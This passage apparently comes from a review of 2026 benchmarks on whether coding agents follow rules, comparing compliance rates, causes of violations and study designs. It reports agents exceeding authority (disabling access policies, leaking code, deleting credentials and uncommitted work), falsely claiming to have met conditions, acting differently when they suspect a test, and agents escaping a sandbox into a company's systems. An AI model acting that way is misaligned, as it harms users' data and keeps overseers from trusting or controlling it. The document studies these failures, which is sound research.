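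Controlled tasks avoid some of these problems, because researchers can record everything the agent does. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave agents 358 coding tasks from real repositories. Each request came with a list of constraints, about eight per task and 2,836 in total. An agent might have to reproduce a bug before fixing it, edit only the files in one folder or report which commands it ran. The constraints were in the user's request, so a failure to load an instruction file can't explain a violation.

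The researchers tested 19 combinations of model and scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the Cline scaffold, did best, meeting 70.1% of the individual constraints and passing every checklist item on 19.0% of the tasks. The second measure is strict because the average checklist has almost ten items, including some about the order or priority of the constraints, and leaving one command out of the final report can fail the whole task. An agent fails even when it correctly sacrifices a low-priority constraint to meet a more important one.

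Agents may also follow a rule only because they would have acted that way anyway, so *Harness-IF* singles out rules that go against what models do unprompted. It tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks, each with several user messages. Depending on the model, agents passed 72.1% to 85.9% of the rule checks overall, but their pass rate was 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower on rules that went against unprompted behavior.

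Voria and colleagues had no comparison without the rule, so their 59.8% probably includes some code that the agents would have written anyway. The gap between the two kinds of rules doesn't show why agents break them, because an agent that overlooks a rule and one that prefers its default to the rule both produce the default code.

### How few of these rules concern security

Very little of this evidence concerns security rules. Voria and colleagues obtained accepted scripts for 48 of the 99 security rules that seemed possible to check from the changed files, and only 18 of those 48 rules were ever relevant to a commit.

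Agents followed these 18 rules in 58.6% of relevant commits on average, about the same as for all rules. The median was 98.7%, so agents followed at least half of the rules almost every time, and compliance with the other half must have averaged below 20%. This split is based on only nine rules on each side, and some of the scripts may be wrong.

A study of commits also can't detect violations that don't change the project's files, such as a command that turns off the invoicing app's access policy on the live database.

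Zhu and colleagues recorded the commands that agents ran. Across 14 combinations of model and scaffold, agents met 68.7% of the constraints on security and dangerous operations, the second-highest rate among ten categories. But the category contains only 49 constraints, from 48 tasks, and running more models on the same tasks doesn't add new ones, so the margin of error could be as much as 13 points either way. The researchers warn against treating the figure as evidence that agents are reliably better at security.

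The 68.7% mixes rules that affected the agent's choices with rules that made no difference. Zhu and colleagues point out that constraints in the highest-scoring categories are often prohibitions or boundaries, which an agent can satisfy just by being conservative. An agent that fixes a date format under a rule against printing passwords will probably pass, because nothing in the task gives it a reason to print one. The judging model also had instructions to pass the agent when a constraint was conditional and its condition never arose.

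### What the pattern of violations suggests

Voria and colleagues found that 86.2% of rules with at least five relevant commits were either always followed or never followed. If agents forgot rules at random, the same agent would follow a rule in some commits and forget it in others. For example, if agents had an independent 60% chance of following any rule in any commit, only about 9% of rules would be always followed or never followed after five commits. Random forgetting is therefore unlikely to explain most violations.

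Something stable about the rule, the project or the check must therefore affect compliance. The scaffold may never load the file containing the rule for that kind of work, or the rule may be phrased so that the agent never applies it. The agent's default behavior may also conflict with the rule every time. The checking scripts could account for part of the pattern, since a faulty script returns the same wrong result each time. They also examined whole files and not just the agent's changes, so an old violation could count against the agent each time it edited that file. A rule that an agent consistently misses and one that it consistently overrides would both have a compliance rate of 0%.

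How much a rule hinders the task is a better clue, because an agent has little reason to override a rule that doesn't get in its way. Zhu and colleagues told the model that generated their constraints to discard any that would make the task infeasible. Five engineers then reviewed the constraints from 50 tasks and judged 94% of them feasible. Across the 14 main combinations, adding constraints raised the share of completed tasks by a negligible 0.7 percentage points on average. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 45.3% to 43.6%.

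Agents therefore seem to have failed few tasks because they obeyed the constraints, yet even the best combination broke three in ten constraints. This suggests that many violations in ordinary work don't involve a hard choice between the rule and the goal. The evidence is indirect, because an agent could have kept its completion rate up by ignoring the constraints that got in its way.

The lowest-scoring category also suggests that agents miss some rules rather than override them. Agents met only 41.0% of the constraints on output format and reporting, such as listing the commands they had run. Adding a line to a final report takes little work and can't make a test fail, so an agent gains almost nothing by leaving it out. Agents also satisfied only 46.7% of requirements to do one thing before another, compared with 58.1% of requirements to satisfy several constraints together. Some of these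 ordering failures may be shortcuts, since reproducing a bug before fixing it takes extra work. The judging model's verdicts also matched those of human engineers less closely on questions of order and priority, so the scores there are less reliable.

*Harness-IF* provides little evidence that prohibitions are clearly easier for models to follow than other rules. Models broke rules that forbade an action or set a maximum in 20.8% of cases, compared with 23.8% for rules that required an action or set a minimum. Most failures involved required actions, mainly because the benchmark contained more of them.

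### Labels that name a cause

Zhu and colleagues tried to label the cause of each violation directly by having a language model classify 20,726 failures from the 14 main combinations, which didn't include Claude Opus 4.8.

| Label | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Not perceived | 38.2% |
| Deprioritised | 21.9% |
| Partly followed | 14.5% |
| Misunderstood | about 13% |
| Interference from the scaffold | 6.9% |
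| Lack of ability | 5.2% |

The model labelled failures as omissions almost twice as often as overrides, but it saw only the text of the constraint and the judge's brief explanation of why the agent had failed, not the full session record. Its instructions defined a constraint as "not perceived" if the agent showed no evidence of trying to address it, so an agent that noticed a constraint and silently ignored it would also fit that definition.

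The model also had to choose exactly one cause for every failure. When the explanation didn't clearly indicate a cause, the model had to pick the most likely one and mark its confidence as low. Human engineers had separately reviewed a sample of the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and agreed with 89.4% of them, but a correct verdict that an agent broke a rule doesn't establish why it did. Zhu and colleagues describe the labels as hypotheses about behaviour, not measured causes.

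The type of rule may also have influenced the label. The model's most common label was "not perceived" for failures in workflow and testing, and "deprioritised" for failures to keep changes within limits. Skipping a required test leaves no action to interpret, whereas an edit to a file outside the agent's limits usually has an apparent purpose. A labeller could easily read the first as an oversight and the second as a decision, even if both had the same cause.

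The difference may also be real. Agents may tend to forget required steps but knowingly cross boundaries that get in their way. If so, a rule like "never disable the access policy" may not stop them, because it sets a boundary. We can't tell from the labels alone whether the difference is real or comes from biased labelling.

Evidence from actual users has a similar problem. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from public repositories and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. In 38.33% of these, the agent had violated an explicit constraint. A language model attributed 73.68% of those violations to "instruction-following failure".

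The 73.68% figure is correct, but it doesn't show whether agents overlooked instructions or overrode them. The researchers used the label for failures to follow "a clearly received instruction" when no more specific cause fitted. An agent could overlook or override an instruction that was clearly present in the conversation, so the label mostly restates that the agent had an instruction and didn't follow it.

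One of the narrower labels does resemble an override. It covers the 4.91% of constraint violations in which the agent followed its usual practice instead of an explicit instruction, for example by adding checks to a script that the developer had asked it to keep minimal. The true share could be higher, because similar cases with less explicit evidence would probably be placed in the residual category. Even people found the causes hard to judge. Two researchers who labelled the same 100 episodes agreed on the cause in 65% of them, and the model's labels matched their final answers in 72%.

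Tang and colleagues also found that some agents kept breaking a rule, for instance by asking for confirmation, after the developer had repeatedly objected. An agent is unlikely to have missed a rule that the developer has just repeated. But asking for confirmation doesn't help it finish sooner, so this looks more like a persistent habit than a decision to put the task first.

Second, agents sometimes reported that they had met a condition when they hadn't. About one in six constraint violations also involved such a report, calculated from the published shares. An agent that writes about a condition has registered it by the time it writes the report, if not earlier. It may have wrongly believed that it had done the work, or it may have skipped the work and claimed otherwise, but "not perceived" describes neither case well.

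The researchers found damage that was hard to repair in only 11 of the 16,118 episodes, and in most of those the agent had crossed an explicit limit on its authority. One agent, for example, rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer hadn't yet committed. The count includes only damage mentioned in the conversation, so it would miss an invoice leak that the developer hadn't discovered.

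### Whether it matters where the rule appears

If agents mostly overlook rules, moving a rule to a more prominent place should help. *Harness-IF* includes a small experiment on this, in which researchers wrote four pairs of contradictory style rules and put the two rules of each pair in different places, such as the system prompt and the project's instruction file. In other runs they swapped the rules, so that agents' preference for one rule wouldn't make its location seem more effective. They tested nine models, most of them older than those in the main benchmark, and used programs to check which rule each agent had followed.

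The agents followed one rule or the other in 889 of 916 runs. The researchers ranked five locations for rules from strongest to weakest. The system prompt, the instruction file and the user's message tied for first with an average rank of 2.22, followed by tool descriptions at 3.78 and descriptions of skills (reusable sets of instructions) at 4.56. This exact pattern appeared in only six of the nine models, so it may not hold for a given model.

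In this test, a developer would have gained nothing measurable by moving a rule from the instruction file to the system prompt, even though the system prompt formally ranks higher. But each agent had to choose between two style rules, and neither choice made the task harder. An agent might still give more weight to the system prompt when a security rule would keep it from producing a working page.

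Differences between locations were larger in the main benchmark. Agents passed 79.1% of the checks for rules in project files, 73.6% for rules in system prompts and 54.5% for rules in user messages. These figures don't show where a developer should put a rule, because the researchers put different rules in different places, and every rule in the user messages went against the models' defaults. A language model also helped decide about 87% of the verdicts. When the researchers had a second model judge a sample, the two models agreed on only 62.1% of 116 comparable verdicts. The experiment with contradictory rules avoids this weakness because it was scored entirely by programs.

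Changing the whole scaffold can make a much bigger difference. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.4-Mini passed 58.5% of the checklist items in the OpenCode scaffold and 30.8% in Cline on the same requests, while Qwen-3.5-Flash scored 14.1 points higher in Cline than in OpenCode. A model's fixed tendency to put the task ahead of rules can't explain these gaps by itself. The scaffold's prompts and tools must affect whether the model notices a constraint, how much weight the model gives it, or how well the model can follow it, but the comparison can't separate these effects.

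Results from real projects are harder to attribute to the scaffold. Voria and colleagues found average per-rule compliance of 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. But the agents worked in different projects under different rules, so Copilot may have had easier ones.

### A test that would separate omission from override

A more direct test would have the agent restate the rule just before it chooses what to do. An agent that had only overlooked the rule should then follow it, while restating the rule should make less difference to an agent that was overriding it.

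In the invoicing project, the instruction file would contain the rule "never disable the access policy". A team would let the agent investigate the empty page until the query returned no rows, then save the session and make many identical copies of it. The scaffold would add something different to each group of copies, and the agent would continue from there.

| What the scaffold adds | What the group measures |
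|---|---|
| Nothing | How often the agent breaks the rule when it appears only in the instruction file |
| A request to restate an unrelated rule, such as one about naming tests | Whether an interruption alone changes the agent's behaviour |
| A request to list the project rules that affect the next step | Whether the agent can connect the access rule with the empty page |
| A request to restate the access rule and say whether the planned repair would break it | How often the agent breaks the rule after registering it |

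The team would also need sessions without the rule in the file, to find out how often the agent switches the policy off by default.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent switches the policy off in 30 of 100 copies when the scaffold adds nothing, and in 29 when it restates the unrelated rule. If restating the access rule cuts the number to 3, most of the original violations were probably omissions. If the number falls only to 27, omission explains very few of them. A real result might well fall in between, with some violations of each kind.

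The last request also helps to distinguish misunderstandings from overrides, which would otherwise look the same in the results. An agent that restates the rule, answers that its planned repair wouldn't break it and then switches off the policy has misjudged what the rule covers. If it answers that the repair would break the rule and goes ahead anyway, it has overridden the rule.

Asking an agent to list the relevant rules is less conclusive. The question prompts the agent to look for rules, so an agent that names the access rule may not have thought of it otherwise. If the agent fails to name the rule even then, that is stronger evidence that it missed the rule.

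Restating a rule in the request may remind the agent of it, but it may also suggest that the rule is important and that someone might check whether the agent obeys it. In the o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues, a late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A fall from 30 violations to 3 could therefore mean that the agent had been overriding the rule, and that restating it gave it more weight.

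The team could address this objection by making the proper repair harder in some sessions and having the agent restate the access rule in all of them. Violations should rise with the difficulty of the repair if the agent weighs the rule against the task, but rise little if it had merely overlooked the rule. The team could also have the agent restate several other rules at the same time, so that the request doesn't single out the access rule.

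The team needs more runs to detect a smaller effect. About 30 copies per group would usually be enough to detect a fall in violations from 30% to 3%, but detecting a fall from 30% to 20% would take nearly 300 per group. The team should also repeat the test from several saved sessions, because copies of a single session could all reflect something unusual in its history.

If restating the rule does prevent most violations, the team can have the scaffold ask the agent to restate it whenever a customer query returns no rows. This would work whether the request reminds the agent of the rule or gives the rule more weight, as long as it stays effective after the agent has seen it many times.

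## Whether rules hold when they block the task

Agents break many rules that would barely hinder their work. A security prohibition matters most when following it makes the task much harder, so the central test is whether an agent still obeys a rule that blocks the result the user wants.

The studies closest to that test differ in whether the agent is told the limit or has to infer it, and in whether it has a permitted way to finish the task. In the invoicing app, the instruction file states the rule against disabling the access policy, and the agent has a permitted way to make the repair as long as it can edit the sign-in code.

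### Security tasks that agents can't finish within bounds

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) is the harshest test, giving agents 30 web-security tasks in isolated test environments. In each task, a client authorises the agent to look for a weakness in a website, limits what it may do and asks for a secret code as proof. The agent can get the code only by breaking the limits.

In one task, the agent reviews a helpdesk system from an ordinary user's account. Its instructions allow it to try to read a restricted ticket but tell it to avoid changing any ticket's owner. It can't read the ticket unless the owner changes, so an agent that obeys has nothing to submit. In some runs, agents found the forbidden method and stopped without using it.

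The researchers tested eight models, running each three times per task under three sets of instructions. One set told the agent that no limits applied. The other two stated the limits, one in a casual message and the other in a formal brief. Each model therefore had 90 runs without limits and 180 with them.

An automatic check found the correct code, which proves a violation, in the agent's answer in 227 of the 1,440 runs with limits. An agent can also cross the boundary without getting the code, so the researchers had a language model read the remaining sessions, and it flagged another 331. Together, the two counts come to 558 runs, or 39%.

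In 46 of those 331 runs, the code appeared in the output of the agent's commands, which also proves a violation, because the agent had obtained the code by forbidden means even though it never submitted it. The other 285 were identified only by the language model, which flagged too many sessions. An expert found violations in 36 of 50 flagged sessions and in none of 50 cleared ones. Correcting for these false flags lowers the overall estimate from 39% to about 32%.

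| Model | Got the code with no limits | Got the code despite the limits | Any violation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 9.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 32.2% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 67.8% | 23.3% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 18.9% | 45.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.4% | 20.0% | 39.4% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 4.4% | 13.3% |
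| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 4.4% | 24.4% |

Averaged across the models, the written limits reduced the share of runs in which agents got the code from about 50% to 16%. In terms of the weighted-choice example, many of these agents behaved as if the limits carried a great deal of weight, even though obeying them meant failing the task.

The comparison probably overstates how well the limits worked. The instructions without limits explicitly allowed any means of reaching the target, and an agent given no instruction about methods might have been more careful. Some agents also broke the limits and then withheld the code, so completed tasks fell more than violations did.

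Caldwell and colleagues' sample instructions asked the agent to write down only the recovered code and didn't say it could report failure instead. In *ImpossibleBench*, OpenAI's models cheated much less when they had the option to end a run with a report. Caldwell and colleagues didn't test such an option, so a better-written request might have prevented some of the violations.

Making the instructions more formal had almost no effect overall, with violation rates differing by only 0.4 percentage points between the casual and formal versions. Claude Opus 4.8 broke the casual limits 11.1 points more often than the formal ones, but with only 30 tasks, that difference could be chance. Both versions named forbidden actions, so the result concerns tone and layout, not whether a specific prohibition works better than a vague request to be careful.

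### Repositories that ban AI contributions

A rule can also forbid the whole task. Some open-source projects ban AI-written contributions, so an agent that obeys the ban must decline to fix the bug. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tests whether agents follow such rules, using RepoComplianceBench, a set of 106 real issues from 49 repositories. The benchmark also covers rules that require contributors to disclose AI use, run certain checks or leave a step to a human.

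The four agents were Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each had to fix an issue and prepare a pull request, which asks a project to accept a set of changes. The researchers counted an agent as obeying a ban only if it said it was declining because of the project's policy.

| How the ban reached the agent | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
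|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only through the project's own files | 0 of 29 obeyed | 0 of 29 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Reminder to follow the project's AI policy | 0 of 28 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Ban quoted in the instruction file | 0 of 27 | 0 of 29 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Message after the work, naming the broken clause | 4 of 27 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

The zeros for unaided agents are weak evidence of whether agents override a rule, because most of these agents never saw it. Across all four kinds of rule, agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 unaided runs and committed 242 of their 248 violations without opening it.

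Even when the instruction file quoted the ban, agents refused in only 3 of 116 runs. In the final condition, a message sent after the agent had finished named the exact clause it had broken and asked it to correct the submission, which meant withdrawing it. Agents withdrew in 13 of 117 runs, so they were probably not just failing to connect the ban with their task. The study's results contradict its abstract, which states that agents never refused under any condition, but refusals were rare.

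The same kind of message worked much better when the rule required an extra step. After a message pointed out that they had skipped required checks, agents ran them in 58 of 62 runs. They corrected a missing or false disclosure in 64 of 86 runs, and many of the failures were GPT-5.3-Codex naming the wrong company as its developer. The messages all came from the same source and were equally specific about the broken rule, but agents seldom complied when they had to give up their work. This is the most direct evidence from coding tasks that a rule's effect depends on whether it blocks the task.

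Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work and resist instructions that undo it. However, an agent that won't withdraw a finished fix might have declined to start one if the same message had come first. The quoted ban is the closest test of this because the agents received it at the start, but it was in a file and no message drew attention to it.

The agents may also have had a defensible reason to continue. The user had asked for a fix, but the ban came from the project. The study counts saved changes and a completed description as a submission, although nothing reached the project. A developer might reasonably want the agent to prepare the fix, mention the ban and let a person decide whether to submit it. The benchmark has no separate category for that outcome.

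Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. It stayed within the limits in 34% of its ScopeBench runs, but never refused when the instruction file quoted a ban on AI contributions. The source of the rule may explain part of the difference, since ScopeBench put the limits in the same request as the task. The agent could also do useful work within ScopeBench's limits, such as investigating the permitted parts of the site, but none under a ban on AI contributions.

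A rule against disabling the invoicing app's access policy reaches the agent through an instruction file, as the quoted ban does. But like the limits in ScopeBench, it forbids one action and leaves the agent free to investigate. Neither study's rate is therefore a good predictor of how often an agent would obey the rule.

### Where the 19.2% figure comes from

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AuthorizationBench, the benchmark behind the widely quoted figure that AI agents exceed their authority 19.2% of the time. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) uses the figure for its headline but cautions that the rate applies to situations known to encourage overreach.

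The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded what its user authorised. The tasks covered ten areas, including office work, travel, finance and software development. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 in three scaffolds, with two settings for how much the model reasons. Agents exceeded their authority in 1,315 of 6,864 runs (19.2%), and the rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%.

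In one task, the user asks an agent to find out why some code won't compile and to consult a forum. In one run, the agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, although the user had only authorised it to consult the forum. It also found the right fix, so it would have passed a test that checked only the result.

The figure doesn't measure how often agents break explicit prohibitions, because the researchers checked that nothing visible to the agent revealed which action was off limits. The agent had to infer the boundary from the request. The researchers also made sure it could always finish the task without crossing that boundary. Many of these violations are therefore more like the PocketOS deletion, where the rule the agent quoted didn't name the action it took, than like defiance of an explicit ban.

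Every task contains a trigger, the researchers' term for something that pushes the agent towards the unauthorised action. Twelve of the 14 types of trigger are ordinary, such as a vague request, an urgent-looking item next to the ones the user mentioned, or a permitted method that takes more steps than a shortcut. In the other two, which are malicious, someone has planted text telling the agent to take the unauthorised action or forged a document that appears to permit it.

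The researchers compared the two groups using 87 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the trigger was malicious.

| Model | Ordinary trigger | Malicious trigger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.4% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.6% | 16.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.7% | 24.9% |
| All four | 23.5% | 17.6% |

Ordinary pressure led to more violations than planted instructions did for every model, although the difference for GLM 5.3 could be due to chance. This may be because developers train models to resist planted instructions, while a shortcut toward a legitimate goal, such as filling the invoices page, doesn't look like an attack.

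The results combine the 12 ordinary triggers, so they don't show how often agents took a shortcut because the permitted method was longer, which is the trigger closest to the invoicing example. The benchmark also has no version of the tasks without a trigger, so it can't measure how much the pressure contributed.

Agents exceeded their authority about as often when doing so would directly cause harm, such as a privacy breach, as when it wouldn't. In 91 pairs of tasks, the rates were 17.9% and 20.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent therefore may not be much more careful when customer data is at stake.

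Agents that asked the user a question before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't ask. This doesn't prove that asking helped, since a cautious agent may both ask more and overstep less. In 214 of the 313 runs that included both a question and a violation, the agent asked only after the first violation. A rule that requires an agent to stop and report should therefore specify that it do so before changing anything.

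### Explicit prohibitions and unstated limits

A better test of prohibitions would give agents the same tempting task with and without an explicit ban. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark whose violation labels distinguish actions that the instructions explicitly forbid from risky actions that a professional would normally confirm first. But the reported violation rates combine the two, so they don't show whether stating a prohibition helped.

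The benchmark probably contains few explicit prohibitions. A human reviewer checked 20 randomly chosen tasks and found that all of them had natural instructions with no explicit prohibition. When the researchers used a language model to revise the tasks, they told it that prohibitions suppress the behaviour they wanted to study, and to soften any prohibition in a task with unstated limits. They evidently expected prohibitions to work but didn't measure how well.

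The benchmark measures how often agents go beyond unstated limits when the task doesn't require it. It has 648 tasks in seven areas. Each task is designed to have a permitted way to finish and several tempting extra actions. In one, a user asks an agent to run a poll on meeting times and report the winner. Some agents also looked up the voters' profiles or sent calendar invitations in the user's name.

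Across 13 models, the share of runs with a violation ranged from 2.9% for Llama 4 Maverick to 60.5% for Qwen3.6-35B. The most common violation was collecting more data than the task required. The violations were usually unnecessary, because in 86% of the tasks, at least one run by one of eight models finished the task properly without a violation.

This benchmark and AuthorizationBench both show agents exceeding their authorisation even when they could finish the task within it. A conflict between the task and a rule therefore can't explain all unauthorised actions. Many may occur because the agent has a different idea of what the user wanted, and a written limit could correct that without hindering the task much. This helps explain why a rule can be useful even if some agents would break it under enough pressure.

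None of these studies varies both whether the rule is stated and whether the agent can finish the task without breaking it. To test this in the invoicing app, a team would need to run the empty-page task with and without the rule against disabling the access policy, and with and without access to the sign-in code. If stating the rule helped only when the agent could edit the sign-in code, the rule would be correcting misunderstandings but not restraining an agent that had no other way to finish.

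### Why the rates can't be averaged

| Study | What the agent knew about the limit | Could it finish within the limit? | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caldwell and colleagues | The request stated it | No | Runs with a violation | 39%, or about 32% after correction |
| Yang and colleagues, ban quoted | The instruction file stated it | No | Runs without a refusal | 97% |
| Zhang and colleagues | It had to infer the limit | Yes | Runs with a violation | 19.2% |
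| Cao and colleagues | It usually had to infer the limit | Usually | Runs with a violation | 2.9% to 60.5%, depending on the model |

An average of these rates would not be meaningful because the cases differ too much. Some agents broke a stated limit, while others guessed wrongly about an unstated one, and only some had a permitted way to finish the task. The average would also depend on how many tasks each group of researchers happened to write.

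A team can't predict from these rates alone how often its own agents will break a rule, because that also depends on how often the rule blocks a task. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 30% of the tasks that the rule blocks. If the rule blocks one task in 100, the agent will break it in about 3 of every 1,000 tasks. If the rule blocks one task in 10, the agent will break it in about 30 of every 1,000. The benchmarks estimate only how often agents break a rule that blocks the task, which is the 30% in this example, and each covers a different kind of case.

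Only some of the evidence comes from coding. RepoComplianceBench uses real repositories and popular coding agents, but most of its rules concern how people contribute to a project, not what its software must prevent. ScopeBench's agents test websites by attacking them and don't maintain the sites' code. In AuthorizationBench, 32 of the 286 tasks involve software development, but the paper doesn't report a separate rate for them. In Cao and colleagues' benchmark, the largest group of tasks concerns IT and cloud services. The violation rate for that group was 34%, but the agents used simulated tools.

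Another benchmark of coding agents, *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), uses programs to check whether agents follow 823 policies taken from the documentation of 12 repositories. Agents violated 43.1% of the policies that applied to their work. Nearly half of the violations were in the steps agents took while working, such as the commands they ran. The 43.1% figure counts policies, while the other studies count runs, so it can't be added to the table's rates either.

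Unstated limits also cause trouble in coding. SmarterArticles describes an example from *Overeager Coding Agents*, a study led by Yubin Qu of Griffith University. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given a harmless request to clean up some files. It deleted all of them, including the only copy of a production credentials file. A clear prohibition might have prevented this without making the clean-up harder.

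### Whether stronger models do better

A model that can't finish a task may also be unable to break the rule, so weak models can appear to follow rules. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest violation rate in Cao and colleagues' benchmark, but it completed only 27% of the tasks. The six models that completed more than 90% had violation rates of 43% to 61%. Across all 13 models, completion and violation rates had a correlation of 0.86.

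After adjusting for model family and task area, the researchers found no clear link between finishing a task and violating a limit in the same run, so agents did not necessarily have to break limits to succeed. Still, changes in capability can make a safeguard's effect hard to judge. When they put Qwen3.6-35B in a scaffold that separates planning from execution, its violation rate fell from 61% to 8%, but its completion rate also fell from 93% to 24%.

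ScopeBench also tested each model without limits, which makes it possible to adjust for ability. Qwen3.6-35B got the code in 67.8% of runs without limits and 23.3% of runs with them. For Trinity Large Thinking, the rates were 12.2% and 4.4%. Both models got the code about a third as often with limits as without them, so Trinity's lower rate with limits seems to reflect lower ability. Trinity's ratio is rough because it comes from very few successful runs.

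By the same measure, Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable model in the study, did best. It got the code only about 12% as often when the instructions set limits as when they didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was nearly as good at the tasks, got it 45% as often. This measure leaves out violations that didn't produce the code, but Opus's overall violation rate was also less than half of Sonnet's.

AuthorizationBench found no correlation between how often agents completed tasks and how often they exceeded their authority. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 both completed about 95% of the tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 15% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 24%. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce these violations. The overall rate was 19.3% with the low reasoning setting and 19.1% with the high one.

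Yang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are less likely to withdraw their work. They cite GPT-5.5, which never withdrew its work after the message about a ban, and GPT-5.3-Codex, which did so in 2 of 30 runs. That difference is too small to support the claim. GPT-5.5 was also the only model that ever refused when the instruction file quoted the ban.

The results give little reason to expect the problem to disappear or steadily worsen as models become more capable. They vary too much among models with similar ability for ability to be the main explanation. Most of these tasks are also fairly short. AuthorizationBench, for example, gave agents five minutes and 35 turns, so it can't show goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its instructions over a long session.

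### Whether the scenarios exaggerate violations

Researchers designed some of these tasks to make agents misbehave. Cao and colleagues' automatic filter accepted a task only if agents broke a limit in at least two of eight trial runs. About half of the tasks failed the filter and went to human reviewers. The simulated tools also encouraged the extra actions. In the meeting poll, for instance, one tool's output included a field recommending a calendar invitation, and sending one counted as a violation, though some users would be glad to have it sent.

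The researchers describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Caldwell and colleagues say their rates are an upper bound for tasks with a permitted way to finish. AuthorizationBench is based on real incidents, but the researchers chose them because an agent had exceeded its authority. The violations are still real, but because of these selections, the rates describe agents in difficult situations.

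Other features of the studies can instead make agents look more obedient than they are. AuthorizationBench and the benchmark by Cao and colleagues count only unauthorised actions that the researchers listed in advance, so they can miss unexpected violations. Testing an agent only once can also miss violations that would appear in repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of their tasks three times with every agent (a combination of model and scaffold), and 24.3% of the task-agent pairs had at least one violation.

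The exaggeration matters less for comparisons within a study, because every condition uses similarly artificial tasks. Agents complied much more readily when a message asked them to run checks than when it asked them to withdraw their work, and that finding doesn't depend on how often either message would arise in practice. A developer can reasonably rely on such comparisons while ignoring the absolute rates.

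Agents may also behave differently because they suspect a test. ScopeBench's secret codes resemble those in hacking competitions, so a model could easily conclude that the website isn't real. Caldwell and colleagues point out that this belief could make the model more careful than it would be with a real client, or less careful because it treats the boundary as part of a game. Their experiment can't show which effect is larger.

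If models mostly behave better when they suspect a test, measured violation rates would understate the true rates under similar pressure. The o3 experiment gives some reason to worry about this, because the model's honesty varied with its beliefs about the grader. Agents in RepoComplianceBench hardly ever obeyed a ban, and that result is probably less affected by suspicion of a test, because the agents received real bugs from real projects with nothing obvious to mark them as a trap.

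Even when an agent knows that a task is a test, its actions can also have real consequences outside the test. Caldwell and colleagues cite a security incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which agents being evaluated in an artificial scenario left their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

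## How model values and session length affect whether a rule holds

Models of similar ability can differ widely in how often they follow the same rule, as the two Claude models did in ScopeBench. Part of the difference may come from what each model learned to favour in training. A model that has learned to protect customer data would tend to leave an access policy on even without a rule requiring it, and would probably be less likely to follow a rule that exposes the data.

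### Rules that oppose security and privacy

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested rules on both sides of three value conflicts. They ran GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 in OpenCode, which places AGENTS.md in the system prompt.

| Conflict | Rule on the safe side | Opposite rule |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy or utility | Anonymise user records before sending them on | Send the raw records |
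| Security or convenience | Keep test-account passwords out of the source code | Write the passwords into the source code |
| Security or efficiency | Check the user's token again before sensitive operations | Rely on the earlier check |

Each run had 12 coding requests in random order, and each model did ten runs per condition. In half the conditions, comments in the code gave reasons to break the rule. They ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice that outside auditors had found a violation of privacy law. A program searched the agent's code for signs of a violation, such as the wrong anonymisation setting.

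Most of the rates appear only in graphs, but the direction is clear for GPT-5 mini. When the rule favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, its violation rate climbed to 100% by the ninth request. When the rule was to send raw records, it never broke the rule without comments, but broke it almost every time when comments argued for privacy. When the rule protected privacy, it almost never broke it, whether or not comments argued against it.

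Claude Haiku 4.5 also moved towards privacy under pressure and left the passwords out more often as the session went on. Without comments, it rarely broke any rule, and even with them it hardly ever broke the efficiency rule. None of the models drifted much from rules that protected passwords.

Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception on privacy. Its AGENTS.md file required anonymisation with no exceptions, but according to comments in the code, anonymised data made predictions less accurate. Although no failing test prompted it, in some runs Grok acknowledged the policy and then sent names, email addresses and phone numbers anyway, citing the comments.

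Some other violations may have been mistakes. GPT-5 mini and Grok increasingly left out the required passwords even without comments, but the same pattern did not appear when a second language model checked for deliberate violations. The second model did classify GPT-5 mini's violations of the efficiency rule as deliberate.

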